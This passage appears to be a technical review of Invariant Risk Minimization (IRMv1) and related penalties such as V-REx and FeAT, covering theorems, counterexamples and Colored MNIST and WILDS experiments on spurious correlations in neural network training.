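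Chen and colleagues stress that the theorem allows any number of environments, but environments in their data model differ only in $\beta_e$. With unlimited data, the matrix therefore has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, so for three or more environments $\lambda_0$ is zero and the guaranteed time becomes infinite. The network may well still fail to learn in that case, but the theorem does not prove that it will.

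The condition on the penalty weight is easier to meet. It requires $\lambda$ to be at least $1/(\sigma_0 E^{3/2})$ for $E$ environments, which is about 35 for two environments and $\sigma_0=0.01$. The weights of 10,000 or more in the Colored MNIST experiments are far above this.

The noise condition is more restrictive because it requires the standard deviation of the noise to shrink as $1/d^2$ in the dimension $d$. At $d=100$, the noise patch has a length of roughly 0.001, compared with 1 for each feature. A network can hardly use such weak noise to memorise examples, so the theorem concerns learning too little and does not address overfitting.

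### How non-linear is the result?

| Result | Activation | Starting point | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 4.1, ERM | Linear | Small random weights | Every step of a run of fixed length |
| Theorem 4.2, heavy IRMv1 | Smooth, may be non-linear | Small random weights | Training until the penalty is negligible |
| Proposition 4.3, IRMv1 after ERM | Linear | Converged ERM | One step |
| Corollary 4.4, IRMv1 after poor ERM | Linear | Colour learned, shape not | One step |

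Only Theorem 4.2 allows a non-linear activation, and it requires a smooth one. This excludes ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. Under the theorem, the weights also stay so close to their starting values that a smooth activation is almost linear.

The published proof also has a gap. It bounds the slope of the activation by a constant times the size of the weights, which is valid only if the slope at zero is zero. The theorem's conditions allow activations whose slope at zero is not zero, such as tanh and the identity. For the identity, the two-number calculation above gives the same conclusion without that bound, so the result is probably right at least in that case.

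For ERM, Chen and colleagues sketch an extension to non-linear activations. They rely on an earlier theorem, which uses squared loss, that a wide two-layer network behaves like a linear model early in training. They do not give the full derivation for their own setting.

### One step after ordinary training

Proposition 4.3 starts from a fully converged ERM solution, with logits of 1.10 for shape and 1.73 for colour. One IRMv1 step then raises the shape coefficient and lowers the colour coefficient.

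At this starting point, $D_e$ is about $-0.058$ in the environment where colour is wrong 10% of the time and $+0.058$ in the other. The network is underconfident in the first environment, where colour is more reliable, and overconfident in the second. The two values cancel because ERM has found the best output scale for the pooled data.

To reduce the penalty, training has to raise $D_e$ in the underconfident environment and lower it in the overconfident one. Each unit increase in the shape logit raises $D_e$ by 0.076 in the underconfident environment and 0.031 in the overconfident one, which on balance reduces the penalty. Each unit increase in the colour logit raises $D_e$ by 0.105 and 0.190 respectively, which on balance increases the penalty. The penalty therefore pushes the shape logit up and the colour logit down, with colour falling about 1.9 times as fast as shape rises.

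The proof covers only this step and these exact error rates, a restriction that the main text does not state. The conclusion seems to hold more widely. The same calculation gives the same directions when shape is wrong 10% of the time and colour 20% and 25%, which is the other setting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. In the original setting, following the penalty's slope beyond the first step leads to the invariant predictor. Shape's logit rises to about 1.4 while colour's falls, and then shape's settles at 1.10 and colour's at zero.

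The push is weaker when the environments are more alike. If the average colour error stays the same, halving the gap between the environments cuts the push to a quarter.

### When ordinary training misses the stable feature

Corollary 4.4 covers the case where ERM has learned colour but almost nothing about shape. Chen and colleagues conclude that the next IRMv1 step reduces the shape coefficient further, so IRMv1 cannot make up for ERM's failure to learn a feature.

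Their update formulas only partly support this. When $\lambda$ is large, by direct calculation, the shape coefficient falls while colour's logit is below about 1.56. But when colour's logit is 1.73, the value ERM would give it, the penalty increases the shape coefficient even from zero. With these error rates, their linear model also never reaches the corollary's starting point, because shape begins to grow at about 71% of colour's speed and ends with 63% of colour's logit.

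Non-linear networks can reach it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network on inputs whose coordinates are all $\pm1$. The label depends on whether the first two coordinates differ, so neither predicts the label alone. The third coordinate is a spurious feature that agrees with the label in all but a small minority of examples.

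They proved that if this minority shrinks fast enough as the dimension grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn the true rule if the spurious feature were absent. The network learns the spurious feature exponentially fast and soon classifies the majority by a large margin. Those examples then contribute little to the gradient, so the network does not learn the true rule. When the minority is a fixed share of the data, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule too, but keeps the spurious feature.

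*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) contains a similar result for a non-linear two-layer convolutional network. Early in ERM training, the network learns a strong spurious feature, while its weight on a weaker stable feature stays about as small as it was at the start. Both results concern ERM alone. Combined with Chen and colleagues' analysis, they suggest that a fixed period of ERM may leave IRMv1 with no useful feature to strengthen.

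A realistic version of the analysis would need a ReLU and enough noise for the network to memorise. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) studies a network with the same fixed second layer under those conditions and with flipped labels, but without the IRMv1 penalty.

### Training curves and the length of pre-training

Chen and colleagues simulated the linear version of their network with 2,500 examples per environment and $\lambda=10^8$. With the penalty on from the start, the derivatives $D_e$ never rose much above 0.0015, and the loss stayed near 0.69, the value for a network that always outputs zero. After ERM pre-training, the shape coefficient grew under the penalty and the colour coefficient fell, as the proposition predicts. These curves illustrate the theorems well, but the activation is linear, so they do not test whether the results hold for non-linear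 networks.

In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) trained ordinary non-linear networks on Colored MNIST. They tested nine methods for out-of-distribution data, including IRMv1, after 0 to 250 epochs of ERM pre-training. They tried five penalty weights for each method and chose the stopping point by accuracy in the test environment. Even with that advantage, every method failed when started from random weights. IRMv1 reached 54.0%, compared with 68.9% after ERM pre-training. This is good evidence that the trap near zero output also affects non-linear networks, and it explains why the original IRMv1 code needed its warm-up.

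However, Zhang and colleagues found that too much pre-training could lower accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Chen and colleagues write that longer pre-training lets IRMv1 improve the invariant feature more, but they stopped their own ERM pre-training on Colored MNIST at 150 epochs because further training made the results much worse. Memorisation probably explains the difference. In the theory, the noise is too weak for the network to memorise, so training ERM to convergence does no harm, but during a long run on Colored MNIST the network memorises the flipped labels.

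Zhang and colleagues also started networks at the correct solution, which they obtained by training on images without the colour cue. They applied six of the methods, including IRMv1, with the largest penalty weight in their search. As training continued, the networks relied increasingly on colour and test accuracy fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalties may be too weak or may also be low for spurious solutions. In the two-number model with unlimited data, small changes to the invariant predictor always increase the penalty, so this change must come from something that model leaves out, such as sampling noise or the network's flexibility. A good starting point is therefore necessary for IRMv1 to work on this dataset, but not sufficient.

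### Learning more features before applying the penalty

If IRMv1 mostly adjusts features that the network already has, one remedy is to have the network learn more features before applying IRMv1. Chen and colleagues propose Feature Augmented Training (FeAT) to do this. After a round of ordinary training, FeAT divides the examples into those the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. In the next round, it attaches a new classifier and trains the network to lower the worst loss among the groups of misclassified examples. A second term in the loss keeps the earlier classifiers accurate on the examples they got right, so the network retains its old features. The process repeats until a new round yields nothing useful.

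FeAT is similar to Bonsai, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, but requires less computation. Bonsai trains a succession of networks, each on the weaknesses of the earlier ones, and then trains one more network to imitate them all.

Chen and colleagues compared these starting points on two versions of Colored MNIST. The table gives IRMv1's accuracy in the test environment. "Frozen" means they trained only the last layer with IRMv1.

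| Features before IRMv1 | Colour more reliable in training | Shape more reliable in training |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, whole network trainable | 67.3% | 76.9% |
| ERM, frozen | 59.8% | 73.8% |
| Bonsai, frozen | 70.3% | 76.7% |
| FeAT, frozen | 70.6% | 82.3% |

When colour was the more reliable cue, FeAT outperformed frozen ERM features by about 11 points, but it outperformed the usual method, in which the whole network is trainable, by only about 3. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, IRMv1 scored 66.5% and 69.9% with two variants of Bonsai, close to the 68.9% it scored after well-timed ERM.

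On FeAT's frozen features, an ERM classifier scored 17.3% in the test environment and an IRMv1 classifier scored 70.6%. The penalty therefore made the classifier rely on shape rather than colour. But the experiment trained only a single layer on those features, which is much closer to the linear theory than training a whole non-linear network is.

FeAT also depends on stopping at the right round. When colour was more reliable, test accuracy was 11.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 10.1% after three, as the network switched between cues. Chen and colleagues stop when accuracy on the training data and accuracy on the examples to retain add up to less than 130%. The third round's total was 128.8%, only just low enough for it to be rejected.

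FeAT helped IRMv1 less on six datasets from WILDS, a collection of tasks with real changes between environments. Scores rose by 0.6 to 2.3 points on five datasets and fell by 0.1 on the other. The largest gain was on images of tissue from different hospitals, where scores varied between runs by more than the gain. In detecting toxic comments, IRMv1 raised worst-group accuracy from 55.5% to 68.8% after ERM pre-training, but only from 68.1% to 70.3% after FeAT, whose better features had already provided most of that improvement.

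Chen and colleagues also tested the features by fitting new classifiers on them with extra data from outside the training environments. FeAT's features scored 95.3% on the tissue images and ERM's 95.1%, and both scored 77.3% on the comments. ERM had already learned nearly all the useful features that FeAT found on these tasks, which fits the claim behind Theorem 4.1 better than the case for FeAT.

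"Rich" features also lacked a precise definition, a problem that *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (Leng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes up. An earlier abstract of the same work defines rich features as both informative and diverse, and identifies diversity as the main reason methods of this kind do better than ERM on unfamiliar data.

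## Bilinear and ReLU networks as the penalty weight rises

Chen and colleagues' theorems cover IRMv1 early in training, or for a single step after ERM. Wang, He and Cui ask which features a fully trained model keeps as λ rises. They write the exact IRMv1 penalty for a small model with two weights per feature. In that model, the penalty shrinks a feature without completely removing it, though the shrinkage can be very sudden. The penalty also acts on invariant features while their influence is still small.

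### Two weights per feature

In the bilinear model, a feature $X$ passes through two trainable weights. The weight $w$ turns it into a hidden value $wX$, and $\theta$ turns that into the output $w\theta X$. Predictions depend only on the product $\beta=w\theta$, which is the feature's effective weight. If the loss is half the squared error, the expected loss in environment $e$ is

$$R^e(\beta)=\text{constant}-c_e\beta+\tfrac12 q_e\beta^2.$$

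Here $c_e=E[XY]$ is the correlation between feature and label, and $q_e=E[X^2]$ is the feature's second moment.

Weight decay on the two factors adds $\tfrac{\mu}{2}(w^2+\theta^2)$ to the loss. *Smoothing the Edges* (2023) uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to show that the smallest possible value of $w^2+\theta^2$ for a given $\beta$ is $2|\beta|$, so the added term is at least $\mu|\beta|$. *Lasso, fractional norm and structured sparse estimation using a Hadamard product parametrization* (2016) uses this correspondence to fit the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients exactly to zero.

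Near $\beta=0$, learning the feature lowers the loss by about $c|\beta|$, where $c>0$ is the average of $c_e$, and raises the weight decay penalty by $\mu|\beta|$. If $\mu>c$, learning even a small amount of the feature therefore increases the sum of the loss and the penalty.

Wang and colleagues add two idealised penalties to this model. One is quadratic in the weights, $\tfrac12\lambda_2\gamma w^2$, and the other is quartic, $\tfrac12\lambda_4\gamma(w\theta)^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how much the feature varies between environments. With $q$ as the average of $q_e$, the trained model has

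$$|\beta|=\frac{\max\!\big(c-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)},\;0\big)}{q+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

Strengthening the quadratic penalty increases the penalty per unit of $|\beta|$, so at some finite strength it exceeds the benefit of the feature and the feature disappears. The quartic penalty is proportional to $\beta^2$, which is less than any fixed positive multiple of $|\beta|$ when $\beta$ is nonzero and small enough, so keeping a little of the feature always improves the objective.

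In one setting ($c=0.5$, $q=2.25$, $\gamma=1$ and $\mu=0.2$), the feature has weight $\beta=0.133$ without either penalty. The quadratic penalty removes the feature at $\lambda_2=1.05$. A quartic penalty of the same strength leaves $\beta=0.091$, and $\beta$ is still 0.003 at $\lambda_4=100$.

### The exact IRMv1 penalty

An output scale $s$ turns $\beta$ into $s\beta$, so the derivative that IRMv1 penalises is $\beta(q_e\beta-c_e)$. Squaring it and averaging over the environments gives

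$$P(\beta)=\overline{\beta^2(q_e\beta-c_e)^2}=\overline{c_e^2}\,\beta^2-2\,\overline{c_eq_e}\,\beta^3+\overline{q_e^2}\,\beta^4,$$

where the bars are averages over environments. (Halving the squared error makes this a quarter of the squared-loss penalty given earlier.) Since $\beta$ is a product of two weights, the three terms have degrees four, six and eight in $(w,\theta)$, and none has degree two.

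As the weights approach zero, the IRMv1 penalty shrinks faster than weight decay. Halving both weights divides the weight decay by four and the leading term of the penalty by sixteen. With $w=\theta=0.1$ and $\mu=0.2$, weight decay adds 0.002 to the objective, while a penalty with $\overline{c_e^2}=0.4$ adds about 0.00004 per unit of λ. No finite λ changes the slope of the objective at $\beta=0$, so a feature that is worth learning under ERM still starts to grow under IRMv1, although it may stop growing almost at once.

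The IRMv1 penalty has no quadratic term because it depends only on the network's outputs. A penalty on the hidden value $wX$ can have one, and Wang and colleagues show that a penalty that matches the average of $wX$ across environments does. They also show that cross-entropy loss has the same low-order form as squared loss near zero output, so the IRMv1 penalty again starts at degree four. The exact polynomial holds only for squared loss.

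### One invariant and one spurious feature

Suppose the features and labels take the values $\pm1$, so that $q_e=1$. An invariant feature that matches the label 80% of the time in both environments has $c_e=0.6$. Its penalty is $\beta^2(\beta-0.6)^2$, which is zero at the ERM solution, $\beta=0.6$. A spurious feature that matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other has $c_e=0.8$ and $0.4$. ERM also gives it $\beta=0.6$, but its penalty there is 0.0144.

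For small $\beta$, the difference nearly vanishes. The leading coefficient of the IRMv1 penalty is the average of $c_e^2$, which is 0.36 for the invariant feature and 0.40 for the spurious one. This average is the squared mean of $c_e$ plus its variance, and only the variance relates to invariance. IRMv1 thus penalises a weakly learned feature mainly for being predictive. If zero output gives the same loss in every environment, the leading coefficient of V-REx, the variance of the losses, is the variance of $c_e$, which is 0 for the invariant feature and 0.04 for the spurious one.

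The table below is calculated directly from the formula, for one feature at a time and without weight decay. Each entry is the $\beta$ that gradient descent with small steps reaches from the stated starting point.

| λ | Spurious, IRMv1 from ERM | Spurious, IRMv1 from near zero | Invariant, IRMv1 from near zero | Spurious, V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
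| 10 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.07 |

When training starts from small weights, the spurious feature gets stuck near zero once λ passes 8.3, and the invariant feature does once λ passes 11.1. Training therefore suppresses the spurious feature and fully learns the invariant one only when λ is between those values. Above 11.1 it learns almost nothing, as in Chen and colleagues' theorem on training from small weights.

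When training starts from the ERM solution, the spurious feature's weight $\beta$ never falls below 0.5, however large $\lambda$ is. The penalty has a shallow dip at $\beta=0.5$ (0.0125) and a hill at $\beta=0.4$ (0.0128). The global minimum of the whole objective still jumps from $\beta=0.52$ to $\beta=0.08$ at $\lambda=12.5$. The cubic term causes this because it is negative and partly cancels the other two terms at intermediate values of $\beta$.

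The dip remains at every λ only if the variance of $c_e$ is less than an eighth of its squared mean. Correlations of 0.9 and 0.3 don't meet this condition, and the best $\beta$ then falls steeply but without a jump, from 0.37 to 0.25 as λ rises from 5.4 to 5.6.

### Several features together

One feature at a time is a poor guide to a model that has several. In each environment the scale derivative is a sum over features, and IRMv1 squares the sum, so one feature can offset another's contribution. Take two continuous, uncorrelated features with the same correlations as before. The penalty becomes

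$$\big[\beta_c(\beta_c-0.6)+\beta_s(\beta_s-0.6)\big]^2+0.04\,\beta_s^2,$$

where $\beta_c$ belongs to the invariant feature and $\beta_s$ to the spurious one. As $\beta_s$ shrinks, $\beta_c$ can rise a little above 0.6 and keep the bracket at zero. What remains is $0.04\beta_s^2$, which falls steadily to zero, so there is no hill to cross.

As $\lambda$ increases from zero, the solution that starts at ERM changes gradually. Its invariant weight rises from 0.60 to about 0.72 at $\lambda=12.5$, then falls to about 0.65 at $\lambda=100$, while its spurious weight falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and then 0.06. A model that has already learned the invariant feature can therefore lose the spurious one gradually, which may be part of why ERM pre-training helps so much. The invariant weight also shows that a feature's influence can rise and then fall as $\lambda$ increases.

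Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested nearly the same reliabilities on text. In one set-up, they flipped 20% of the labels and inserted a word tied to the class, which agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. They trained only a linear classifier, on sentence features from DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model whose weights they kept fixed.

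Across nine combinations of dataset and type of spurious cue, IRMv1 was 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points less accurate than ERM on familiar data, but 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate on data with the cue reversed.

Grunenwald and colleagues use a classifier with one weight per feature, so near zero both weight decay and the IRMv1 penalty are quadratic in that weight, and neither removes a feature at a finite strength. The contrast between the two penalties requires at least two layers. They also found that cues with real meaning, such as the names of actors in film descriptions, require careful tuning of λ, as one would expect from a penalty whose leading term does not separate unstable predictors from stable ones.

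### Beyond the bilinear model

Wang and colleagues' formula for $\beta$ is exact for squared loss and the two idealised penalties. For larger networks with smooth activations, they prove a result that holds near a value of λ at which a solution stops being stable in exactly one direction in weight space. Under some technical conditions, the network there behaves like a model with one variable, and the new feature grows continuously from zero.

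This theorem requires λ to change the curvature of the objective at the point where the feature appears. The IRMv1 penalty does not do this at zero weights in the bilinear model, so the theorem does not apply there. The sudden drops in the example above happen at values of $\beta$ too large for the low-order terms alone to predict them. Wang and colleagues' experiments on a smooth network, a single tanh unit with eight inputs, use idealised quadratic and quartic penalties rather than IRMv1.

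One experiment with IRMv1 placed the bilinear model at its solution for a given λ, nudged the weights, and counted the steps gradient descent took to undo 90% of the nudge. With a quadratic penalty, the count grows without limit near the strength that removes the feature, because hardly anything pulls the weights back. With IRMv1, the count rose to a finite peak. The negative sixth-degree term flattened the objective around the solution, but the solution stayed stable. For all eight methods tested, the measured counts were within 0.6% of those predicted from the curvature.

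### ReLU networks with one to three hidden layers

The local theorem applies to a ReLU network only while each unit stays on or stays off for each example. It therefore does not cover zero weights, the most important point here, where every unit is at its kink. The known results for these networks come from experiments.

Wang and colleagues built a regression task with labels $Y=\pm1$, one invariant feature, one spurious feature and four features of pure noise. The invariant feature was $0.6Y$ plus noise in each of four environments. The spurious feature was $(0.8+0.3\zeta_e)Y+\zeta_e$ plus weaker noise, where $\zeta_e$ ran from $-1.34$ to $1.34$, so both its correlation with the label and its mean varied between environments. By direct calculation, the best $\beta$ for a model using only the spurious feature would range from 0.18 to 0.75 between environments, which gave IRMv1 a lot of variation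 to detect. In the test environments, the team reversed the spurious feature's relation to the label.

The experiments used a bilinear model and ReLU networks with one, two or three hidden layers of 32 units, trained on 8,192 examples per environment with five random seeds. Every run lasted 3,000 steps with the penalty weight λ held constant. A network's use of a feature was measured as the average size of the output's derivative with respect to that feature, divided by the same average at $\lambda=0$.

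The theory predicts that IRMv1 may follow a non-monotonic path as λ rises and may drop sharply at large λ. In the bilinear model, the IRMv1 path was non-monotonic. Penalties with a quadratic term suppressed the spurious feature at a finite strength, and V-REx shrank it gradually. These broad patterns carried over to the ReLU networks at every depth, but features weakened at different values of λ in different architectures. For penalties with important higher-degree terms, including IRMv1, the behaviour at large λ also depended on the network. The polynomial therefore predicts the kind of path fairly well but is poorly suited to choosing λ.

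Depth complicates the comparison because these networks also had weight decay. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved that as weight decay increases, its competition with prediction error makes a network lose what it has learned. The transition is continuous in networks with one hidden layer and abrupt in deeper ones. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) finds a sequence of these abrupt transitions in deep linear networks, one for each direction in the data.

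When $\beta$ is a product of three weights, weight decay adds a penalty of at least $\tfrac32\mu|\beta|^{2/3}$. Near zero, this penalty rises much faster than any benefit proportional to $|\beta|$, so zero is always a local minimum and a feature must be above a certain size to survive. As IRMv1 shrinks a feature in a deeper network, weight decay may then drive it to zero, so a sharp drop in such a network is not by itself evidence of the jump in the IRMv1 polynomial. Wang and colleagues also used a weight decay of 0.2 with one hidden layer and 0.05 with two or three, so their comparison across depths varies both depth and weight decay.

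In the bilinear model, the penalty harmed invariant features at smaller λ with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. The proposed explanation is that chance differences between environments make an invariant feature look unstable. Sampling noise caused the same problem for the shape cue in the one-number logistic model.

### Digits with a bright corner

Wang and colleagues' most realistic test uses MNIST digits. The task and label noise are the same as in Colored MNIST, but the spurious feature is a bright patch in the top left corner. When this feature is coded as $\pm1$, its correlation with the label averages 0.70 over four training environments, varying only between 0.66 and 0.74, and is $-0.70$ in the test environments. The network has the same layers as in the original Colored MNIST experiment.

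They report results as AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher output than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5, and the label noise limits even a network that perfectly recognises the digit groups to an AUC of about 0.75. To test whether the network still recognised digits, they also averaged its outputs with and without the patch and scored the result against the unflipped labels.

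In the first version, all four environments contained the same digit images and the same flipped labels, so only the patch differed. ERM scored 0.215 in the test environments. V-REx at $\lambda=30{,}000$ scored 0.735 and reduced the response to the patch to 0.6% of ERM's. Its score on unflipped labels stayed at 0.974, compared with 0.977 for ERM. With IRMv1, the network began to get worse at recognising digits earlier in the scan of λ.

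The polynomial offers an explanation. The patch has an average $c_e^2$ of 0.491, and variation between environments accounts for only 0.0009 of that. In the one-feature model with squared loss, shape alone, with $c_e=0.5$, would do better than the patch alone only when λ is at least about 270. But training from small weights fails to learn shape once λ passes 16. The real network used cross-entropy and learned both cues together, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest that IRMv1 starts to harm the digit features at a much lower λ than it takes to stop the network using the patch. V-REx doesn't have this problem here, because shape has the same relation to the label in every environment and so contributes nothing to V-REx's leading term.

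In the second version, Wang and colleagues gave each environment its own digits and matched them closely across environments. The values of λ that weakened the response to the patch overlapped more with those that damaged digit recognition than in the first version. V-REx at $\lambda=1{,}000$ scored 0.545 in the test environments and 0.961 on unflipped labels. Wang and colleagues ended IRMv1's curve at the first λ for which its average score on unflipped labels was 0.55 or lower, close to chance.

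Both versions used a constant λ from the first step, with no ERM warm-up. This isolates the effect of λ, but Zhang and colleagues had already found that IRMv1 fails on Colored MNIST under this condition. The damage to the digit features may therefore come more from the starting point than from the value of λ, and a scan that began from ERM-trained weights could give quite different results.

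## Non-linear representations: counterexamples and guarantees

The IRMv1 failures described so far were mostly due to initialisation, training length or too few examples. With a non-linear representation, IRMv1 can fail even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, because some predictors that use spurious features have a penalty of zero or close to it. The guarantees for non-linear representations mostly concern the original two-level IRM problem, and they assume that training finds an optimum.

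### A small penalty in training and failure elsewhere

Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal invariant one on almost all the training data and relies on spurious features almost everywhere else. They use the same Gaussian model as in their linear theorem. Given a label $y=\pm1$, the invariant features $z_c$ have mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$. The $d_e$ spurious features $z_e$ have mean $y\mu_e$, where $\mu_e$ depends on the environment, and we can take their variance to be 1. The network receives $x=f(z_c,z_e)$, where $f$ can now be any function that maps different features to different inputs. A flexible enough representation can therefore recover $z_c$ and $z_e$ from $x$.

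The ideal invariant predictor has the logit $\beta_c\cdot z_c+\beta_0$, where $\beta_c=2\mu_c/\sigma_c^2$ and $\beta_0$ is the log-odds of the label.

In high dimensions, nearly all samples from a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its mean, here $\sqrt{d_e}$. Draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, with $\epsilon$ above 1, around $\mu_e$ and another around $-\mu_e$ for every training environment. Together, these balls $\mathcal B$ contain nearly all the training data. The representation hides the spurious features inside the balls and passes them on outside:

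$$\Phi(x)=\begin{cases}(z_c,\,0)&\text{if } z_e\in\mathcal B,\\(z_c,\,z_e)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The classifier applies $\beta_c$ to the invariant features and ERM's coefficients to the spurious ones. The resulting predictor is the ideal invariant predictor inside the balls and the ERM predictor outside them.

The probability $p$ that a training example falls outside the balls is at most

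$$\exp\!\big(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

With $d_e=100$ and $\epsilon=2$, this is under four in a million, so a training set of 50,000 would contain fewer than 0.2 such examples on average.

Only those rare examples contribute to the penalty. Inside the balls, the predicted probabilities are right on average, so their contributions cancel. Rosenfeld and colleagues penalise the gradient with respect to all the classifier's coefficients, and their bound on the penalty is of order

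$$p^2\big(c_\epsilon d_e+\overline{\|\mu_e\|^2}\big),$$

where $c_\epsilon$ depends only on $\epsilon$ and the bar is an average over environments. The factor in brackets reflects how large the spurious features are outside the balls. It normally grows only in proportion to the dimension, while $p^2$ shrinks exponentially.

The proof treats the gradient for the invariant coefficients as exactly zero, which is not quite right because ERM's coefficients outside the balls need not be optimal for any single environment. But that part of the gradient is at most $p$ times the average size of the invariant features there, so the penalty is still exponentially small.

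The same reasoning covers IRMv1, which has only one output scale. An example with logit $f$ contributes at most $|f|$ to the derivative $D_e$, so

$$D_e^2\le p^2\,\big(E\big[\,|f|\;\big|\;z_e\notin\mathcal B\,\big]\big)^2.$$

If one example in a million falls outside the balls and the average logit there has size 100, the penalty is at most $10^{-8}$. Even with $\lambda=100{,}000$, the penalty term adds at most 0.001 to that environment's objective.

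### What happens on test data

Now take a test environment whose mean is at least $(\sqrt\epsilon+\delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ away from every $\mu_e$ and every $-\mu_e$. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, with $E$ training environments, the predictor is the same as ERM on all but a fraction

$$q=\frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}$$

of the test data. For two environments and $\delta=2$, $q$ is about 2%. The proof uses a variance that is $d_e$ times too large and a tail bound that is too small. Correcting both makes $q$ smaller whenever there are at least two spurious features. At $d_e=100$, even $\delta=0.3$ then leaves under 1% of the test data inside the balls.

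If the spurious features also point strongly enough to the wrong label, the predictor's error rate is above $97.5\%-q$. This bound assumes that ERM's coefficients on the spurious features work reasonably well in every training environment, which is the situation IRM was designed for.

Reversing a correlation is not enough to cause this failure. The construction places balls around both $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$, so an exact mirror image of a training environment falls inside the balls, where the predictor is still invariant. The test environment in Colored MNIST is such a mirror image, since colour is wrong 90% of the time there and 10% of the time in one training environment. Both colours are also common in training, so a network has no unfamiliar colour to treat differently. Kamath and colleagues make a related objection, that the example relies on environments that barely overlap.

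The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training finds it. The objective can be lower for this predictor than for the ideal invariant one. If using the spurious features lowers the loss on the rare examples, the reduction in loss is proportional to $p$ and the penalty to $p^2$, so for any fixed $\lambda$ the reduction outweighs the penalty once $p is small enough. But gradient descent would have to build a representation that switches at the edge of the balls, with almost no examples there to learn from. A real network is more likely to extend its behaviour on the training data more smoothly, which could be better or worse.

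The inequality for $D_e^2$ matters more for regularisation than the particular construction does. It allows very large logits where training examples are rare enough, and the penalty does not limit outputs where there are no training examples. A small training penalty is therefore no evidence that a network's outputs will be moderate on unfamiliar inputs. ERM has the same weakness, as does any penalty that depends only on the outputs for training examples. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternatives to IRM.

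Khezeli and colleagues attributed this failure to a near-zero eigenvalue, which arises because the spurious coordinates of $\Phi$ are almost always zero. With IRMv1's single output there is no such eigenvalue, but the penalty is still tiny, so the rarity of examples with non-zero spurious coordinates is enough to cause the failure.

### Zero penalty without invariance

A predictor can also meet the IRMv1 condition exactly without being invariant, even when every kind of input is common in training. Arjovsky's PhD thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), left open whether some non-invariant predictors would survive both the ERM term and the penalty. Kamath and colleagues found one that does in a problem with two binary inputs.

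Shape $X_1$, colour $X_2$ and the label $Y$ are all $\pm1$. Shape differs from $Y$ 10% of the time in every environment. Colour differs from $Y$ 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment. Shape is the better cue in training, so this problem looks easier than Colored MNIST. The loss is half the squared error, and the data are unlimited.

Consider predictors of the form $w_1X_1+w_2X_2$. Let $a=0.8$ be the correlation between shape and label, and let $b_e$ be the correlation between colour and label, which is 0.6 and 0.5 in the training environments. The penalty is zero in environment $e$ when

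$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2\,ab_e=w_1a+w_2b_e.$$

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves $2w_1w_2a=w_2$. One possibility is $w_2=0$, which gives the zero predictor and the invariant predictor $0.8X_1$. The other is

$$w_1=\frac1{2a}=0.625,\qquad w_2=\pm\sqrt{\frac12-\frac1{4a^2}}=\pm0.331.$$

Kamath and colleagues found these extra solutions numerically, and Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, then worked out the algebra. The solution with a positive colour weight has the lowest training loss of any with zero penalty.

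| Predictor | Shape weight | Colour weight | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 as λ → ∞ | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Zero output | 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |

(Kamath and colleagues give 0.28 for ERM's test loss, but their ERM predictor has a loss of 0.30 there by direct calculation. The ranking is the same either way.)

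As $\lambda$ rises, the best IRMv1 predictor moves smoothly from the first row to the third, so a heavier penalty makes it rely more on colour.

The penalty does not detect the problem because two errors cancel. When both cues point to $+1$, the predictor outputs 0.956, but the average label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. When shape points to $+1$ and colour to $-1$, it outputs 0.294, but the average label is 0.385 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The first output is too large and the second too small, so rescaling both by the same factor does not help. Full IRM rejects this predictor because it lets a classifier correct each output separately, and the two environments need different corrections.

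Adding more training environments would not make this predictor's penalty non-zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output scale is an average over the types of example, weighted by their frequencies, which change linearly with colour's error rate. The derivative is therefore also linear in the error rate, and if it is zero at two error rates, it is zero at all of them. This means the predictor also has zero penalty in the test environment, where its loss is more than twice that of the invariant predictor. With a very large $\lambda$, the IRMv1 objective is lower for this predictor than for the invariant one whenever colour's average error rate in training is below about 29%.

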